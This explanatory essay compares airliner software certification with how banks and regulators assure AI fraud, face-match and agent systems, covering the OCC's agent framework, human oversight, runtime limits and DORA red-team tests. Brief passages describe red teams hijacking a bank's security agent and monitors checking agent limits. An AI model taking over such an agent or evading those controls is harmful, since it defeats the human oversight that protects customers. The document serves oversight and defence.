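DO-178C is the main standard for software in airliners. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and aviation authorities accept it as a way of showing that software meets their safety rules. Engineers first grade the software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author has to do the checking.

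Many of the objectives concern traceability. Each requirement must lead to code and tests, and engineers must remove or justify any code that does not trace back to a requirement. At Level A, they must also show that their tests exercised every condition in every decision. Suppose a payment program releases money if

A and (B or C)

where A means that the customer has passed the identity check, B that the payment is under 1,000 pounds, and C that an analyst has approved it. The tests must show each condition changing the result while the other two stay the same. Four of the eight combinations are enough:

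| A | B | C | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C.

This works well for a payment rule but reveals almost nothing about a face-matching network, whose code contains hardly any if-then decisions. Every selfie goes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement.

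Traceability is one of five conditions that aircraft certification takes for granted:

| Condition | In an aircraft | In a bank's identity and security systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirements | Engineers write them down and test against them | Possible for payment rules, but not for "the same living person" |
| Frozen configuration | The approval covers one version, and the maker must assess every change | Banks retrain fraud models, and vendors replace face checks |
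| Traceable code | Every line leads back to a requirement | Possible for ordinary code, but not for a model's weights |
| Described environment | Known ranges of speed, altitude and temperature, and a trained crew | Untrained customers, and fraudsters who change their methods on purpose |
| An authority that signs | A public authority approves the aircraft before it carries passengers | Usually only the bank's own managers |

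Bank supervisors approve some models in advance, notably those that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. They don't normally approve fraud models or face checks in advance. Instead, examiners visit the bank and look at how it manages these systems, which are often already in use.

Aircraft certification can also fail when an assumption about people is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push their noses down repeatedly. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

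### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until each depends on evidence or a stated assumption. A careful case also lists what could defeat each claim.

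For the example payment system, the main claim might be that at most 1 payment in 25,000 leaves without the account holder's informed agreement to the amount and payee. It could rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The software releases money only after a passed check and a confirmation of the same amount and payee | Exhaustive search of the payment rules, and a proof of the protocol | An insider who can alter the database, or running code that differs from the checked code |
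| The person who passed the check was the account holder | Measured error rates for the face match and liveness check | A new kind of fake, or a relative with a similar face |
| The account holder understood the payment and wanted it | Trials of the confirmation screen, and customers' fraud reports | A fraudster who tells her what to press |
| The fraud model and the analysts stop most payments for which either of the two previous claims fails | A random sample of flagged payments, and planted test cases | Frauds that fool both |
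| The evidence still applies | Version records, recent audits and drift alarms | Late fraud reports, or an unannounced update |

The weakest claim is that the account holder understood the payment and wanted it. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Take the earlier bank with 1,000 frauds among 10 million payments a day, and suppose that its model flags 90 percent of each kind of fraud. In 550 cases a thief has taken over the account, and in 450 a fraudster has talked the customer into paying. If analysts refuse flagged payments of these two kinds at PixSim's rates, 85 and 55 percent, the number of frauds that get through each day is

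550 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.85) + 450 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.55) ≈ 129 + 227 = 356

The main claim allows 400, so it holds. This assumes that analysts refuse 55 percent of the payments that fraudsters talk customers into, but nobody has measured that rate, and the claim fails if it is below about 44 percent. The bank could telephone a random sample of customers after they pay someone new and ask who suggested the payment. Some would repeat the fraudster's story, so the survey would undercount the payments that fraudsters prompted.

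### The US guidance on models

In US banks, managing this kind of evidence is called model risk management. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main guidance on it, SR 11-7, in 2011. In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

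The agencies define a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The bank's fraud score fits this definition, and its face-match score probably does too. The payment rules don't, because the definition excludes ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

Validating a model has three components:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the purpose. A validator might object that a fraud model learned from payments that the bank had blocked and simply labelled as fraud. Where theory is little help, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using tools that help people interpret it.
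- Outcomes analysis: whether the model's outputs match what later happened. For fraud, this runs into the problem that blocked payments have no outcome.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

All of this depends on "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing to get them fixed. A validator who can see that a fraud model is weak but can't delay its launch meets only part of that description. DO-178C requires independent checking for a similar purpose, but it specifies which objectives need an independent person, whereas the US agencies leave each bank to organise the work.

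How much work a bank puts into validating a model should depend on how much it relies on the model and for what. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start using it earlier if it takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. A bank facing a new wave of deepfakes could start using a new detector this way.

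The guidance is not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against a violation of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor management of models. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance. However, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), a commentary in American Banker, points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law on congressional review.

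The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents in a footnote, which describes both as new and changing fast. It therefore covers the bank's fraud score but not the security agent that can block accounts. The agencies say banks should still use their general risk management to decide which controls the excluded systems need.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

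### The OCC's framework for AI agents

The OCC was the first to address the excluded systems. On 4 November 2026 it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners judge how banks use AI. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots and coding assistants.

The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure and not to technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for grading a use: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how far anyone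 can explain its output, and where the system came from. The four grades, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces them, are illustrations and not fixed categories:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Paying autonomously, deciding on credit in real time, releasing payments held for fraud |
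| 2, high | Acts directly under human monitoring, or carries great weight in a decision | Helping to assess loans, contacting customers, settling money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve | Summarising documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

An agent that released the payments waiting in the analyst's queue would belong in Tier 1. An examiner could reasonably place the security agent that blocks accounts in either Tier 1 or Tier 2. It acts directly on customers, but a block that ends within 24 hours is easier to reverse than a payment. The OCC gives no formula for choosing between the tiers.

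The framework describes two forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to stop an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. These conditions are sensible, and evidence on tired and hurried reviewers supports them, but a reviewer can meet them all and still miss half the fraud. An examiner would learn more from testing the reviewer on planted cases.

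The OCC accepts that validating a system once may not be enough. An agent may answer the same request differently at different times, and its supplier may change the underlying model. According to Greenberg Traurig, suitable methods include red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its faults, and using one language model to grade another's output. The grading model also needs testing, since it may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades.

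The framework comes closest to verification where it deals with an agent's purpose. It suggests that banks state an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Anything the agent does outside its approved purpose may count as a failure of control, even if the result looks reasonable. A testable statement of limits is a partial specification. For example, a runtime monitor could check the rule "the agent may block at most 50 accounts an hour, each for at most 24 hours", but not "the agent may help to protect accounts". The framework also mentions rate limits, restricted permissions and ways of suspending an agent, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

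Customers' own agents need different treatment because the bank doesn't control them. Crowell & Moring advise banks to work out how to identify such an agent, establish what the customer has authorised, limit its transactions and cut off its access. However, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

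### What examiners can do about a weakness

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Departing from it isn't by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct a problem. Since 2 November 2026, such a finding from the OCC or FDIC has required either an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. An examiner who finds that analysts approve every alert within two seconds can raise the issue, but unless the bank has broken the law, she can insist on a change only if the bank stands to lose enough money to meet that test.

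Examiners are nevertheless asking banks detailed questions about AI. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, reports that the three federal agencies want to know what limits banks place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers.

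The FDIC has also begun to reconsider how it examines banks' information technology. It released a request for information on 27 November 2026, separate from the promised request on AI models. Responses are due by 15 January 2027, 45 days after formal publication on 1 December. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from "appropriately controlled experimentation". It also asks whether its ratings are fair, and how it should assess software patching, ransomware, threats from AI and the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Hill (2026), in *FDIC Eyes Potential Overhaul Of Bank IT Exam Practices*, describes the review as comprehensive. It could eventually change what examiners look at, but for now the FDIC is only collecting opinions.

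### Models that the bank cannot inspect

Banks buy many of these systems from sellers who may refuse to reveal the code, training data or method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge this in SR 26-2 but say the same principles apply. The bank should still understand the product's design and development data as far as it can, and check the results itself.

Banks can do much of that checking from outside. A bank can run its own collection of fakes and genuine selfies through a vendor's face check, record the errors, and repeat the test after each update. But it can't see which fakes the vendor trained the product on, so its test may include some of the same ones. The National Law Review notes that the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of important changes and give them the right to test, restrict or end their use of a system.

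Some banks may not know that they have bought AI. A vendor can add it in a routine update, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, so state examiners may ask for software inventories even from a bank that reports no use of AI. The vendor's product can also rely on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract, according to Greenberg Traurig. The bank remains accountable to its regulator if that model fails.

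In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers to replace the 2023 version. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the proposal would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. This is realistic for a small bank, which has little power to demand a large technology company's source code. The agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Jones Walker's *Compliance Update* (2026).

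Shared assessments could spare banks from repeating the same tests on the same product. In November 2026 three industry associations set up a council to write voluntary standards for assessing technology suppliers. The FDIC and state supervisors support it, but they will take part only as observers and will not certify anyone, according to National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026). Even with a good assessment, each bank would still need to test how the product works with its own customers and software.

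### Europe's exemptions and its attack tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties do not apply to most of the example payment system. The Act treats remote biometric identification, which picks a person out of a database without their active involvement, as high-risk. It excludes biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at login. It also treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud.

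The exemptions depend on what a system is used for. If a bank used the same model to detect fraud and to decide who gets a loan, the loan decision would still be high-risk. A tool that analysed a customer's voice for signs that a fraudster was coaching her might also be high-risk, because the list includes systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the fraud exception applies only to the entry on credit. The Act may therefore place its heaviest duties on the voice tool, which addresses the weakest claim in the assurance case, while exempting the face check.

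Even if a system were classed as high-risk, an outside authority would not normally have to approve it. The company that supplies a credit-scoring system, for example, checks for itself that the system complies with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

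The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) affects the payment system more directly. Since January 2025 it has required EU financial firms to withstand and recover from technology failures and cyberattacks, whether or not AI is involved. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function, using methods that range from scans for known weaknesses to full simulated attacks.

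Authorities also select important firms for threat-led penetration testing, which normally takes place at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals are likely to target the bank and how those criminals work. A red team then attacks the live systems for at least 12 weeks without most of the bank's staff knowing. The team might try to deceive an employee, take over the security agent, or make the agent block genuine customers. Afterwards the bank has to fix the faults the test found.

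This test comes much closer than a policy review to showing how the system, including its people, works in practice. Afterwards, the authority attests that the bank carried out the test properly, but not that the bank is secure. Three years is a long time between these tests when an attack tool may be only months old, although the yearly tests fill part of the gap.

### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks allowed to calculate their capital needs with their own models, but cover all the models those banks use. The five principles deal with identifying and grading models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

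The principles differ from the US guidance in two ways. They cover models with qualitative output, so they may apply to a language model that writes an assessment of a payment. They also require each bank to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk. The American Banker commentary similarly urges US banks to make a named person, rather than a committee, responsible for each AI agent in a critical process.

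The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and grade each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Controls on data, testing, human oversight and changes would depend on the grade. The US agencies left agents out of their own guidelines about five months later. Singapore's proposals resemble the OCC's framework, and neither sets a maximum error rate.

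### Is a good process enough?

Defenders of this approach usually argue that a detailed rule would be out of date before banks had finished complying with it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the US agencies as signalling that the speed of change makes definitive guidance impractical, but insists that banks must still face the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for regulating AI. Flexibility also spares small banks from procedures designed for large ones. Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, wants less oversight for smaller institutions, according to Randall (2026), in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*.

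Aviation partly supports this position. DO-178C consists mostly of process objectives, and meeting them does not establish a failure rate, yet airliner software has an excellent safety record. But DO-178C also requires testing the finished code against every requirement, and an aviation authority can refuse approval. The US guidance on models has no equivalent of either.

The opposing complaint is that process rules produce documents rather than working controls. The American Banker commentary notes that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had a risk committee. It argues that a policy against unapproved AI tools is only an instruction until the bank can show that staff follow it. Assurance cases have failed in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its safety case should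 have identified the hazard, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

US regulators now concede that their own 2023 guidance on suppliers led to checklist compliance and rewarded process over substance, according to Mondaq's *Overhauled Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). More than 100 institutions helped to develop the financial industry's newest framework, which has 230 control objectives. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that many of these objectives correspond to specific system behaviour and to evidence that should survive an audit. That is better than a list of policies, but a bank could still have a documented procedure for every control and not know what share of fraud it catches.

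Regulators could ask for that number without prescribing any technology. A bank might have to report its detection rate from a random sample of flagged payments, its analysts' miss rate on planted cases, and the age of both measurements. NIST's limits for face matching show that a public body can write a numerical standard in this field. A bank might plant easy cases to improve its score, so outsiders could choose the cases instead, much as DORA's red teams choose their attacks.

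Another objection is that strict approval would hurt defenders more than attackers, because fraudsters do not have to validate anything. The OCC has warned that AI makes attacks faster and easier, while also helping banks defend themselves (Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026)). In the Turing Institute's experiment, the newer detector's catch rate on the newer fakes was 35 percentage points higher than the older detector's. At that rate, a bank that faced 1,000 such fakes a month would miss another 350 for each month it waited for approval to use the newer detector.

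But a hurried update can also do harm, as CrowdStrike's customers found. The newer detector accepted fewer of the genuine older videos, so switching to it overnight might have locked out many legitimate customers.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices get future updates approved in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, the tests each change must pass and the results required. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A bank could approve updates to its detector in the same way, by agreeing on the tests in advance, trying each new version on a small share of customers, and returning to the old version if too many of them fail the identity check.

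The argument about speed applies mainly to updates of this kind. It is a weak reason to avoid limits on what an agent may do, because a cap of 50 blocked accounts an hour does not delay a new detector. It also does not settle how much power examiners should have. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants the agencies to withdraw their new restrictions on supervisory criticism. She argues that the restrictions could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

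Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to 85,000 pounds per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The rule concerns results, so banks can choose their own technology, but they have a financial reason to find out whether customers understand what they are confirming. Losses to this kind of fraud still rose in 2025, although nobody knows how much they would have risen without the rule.
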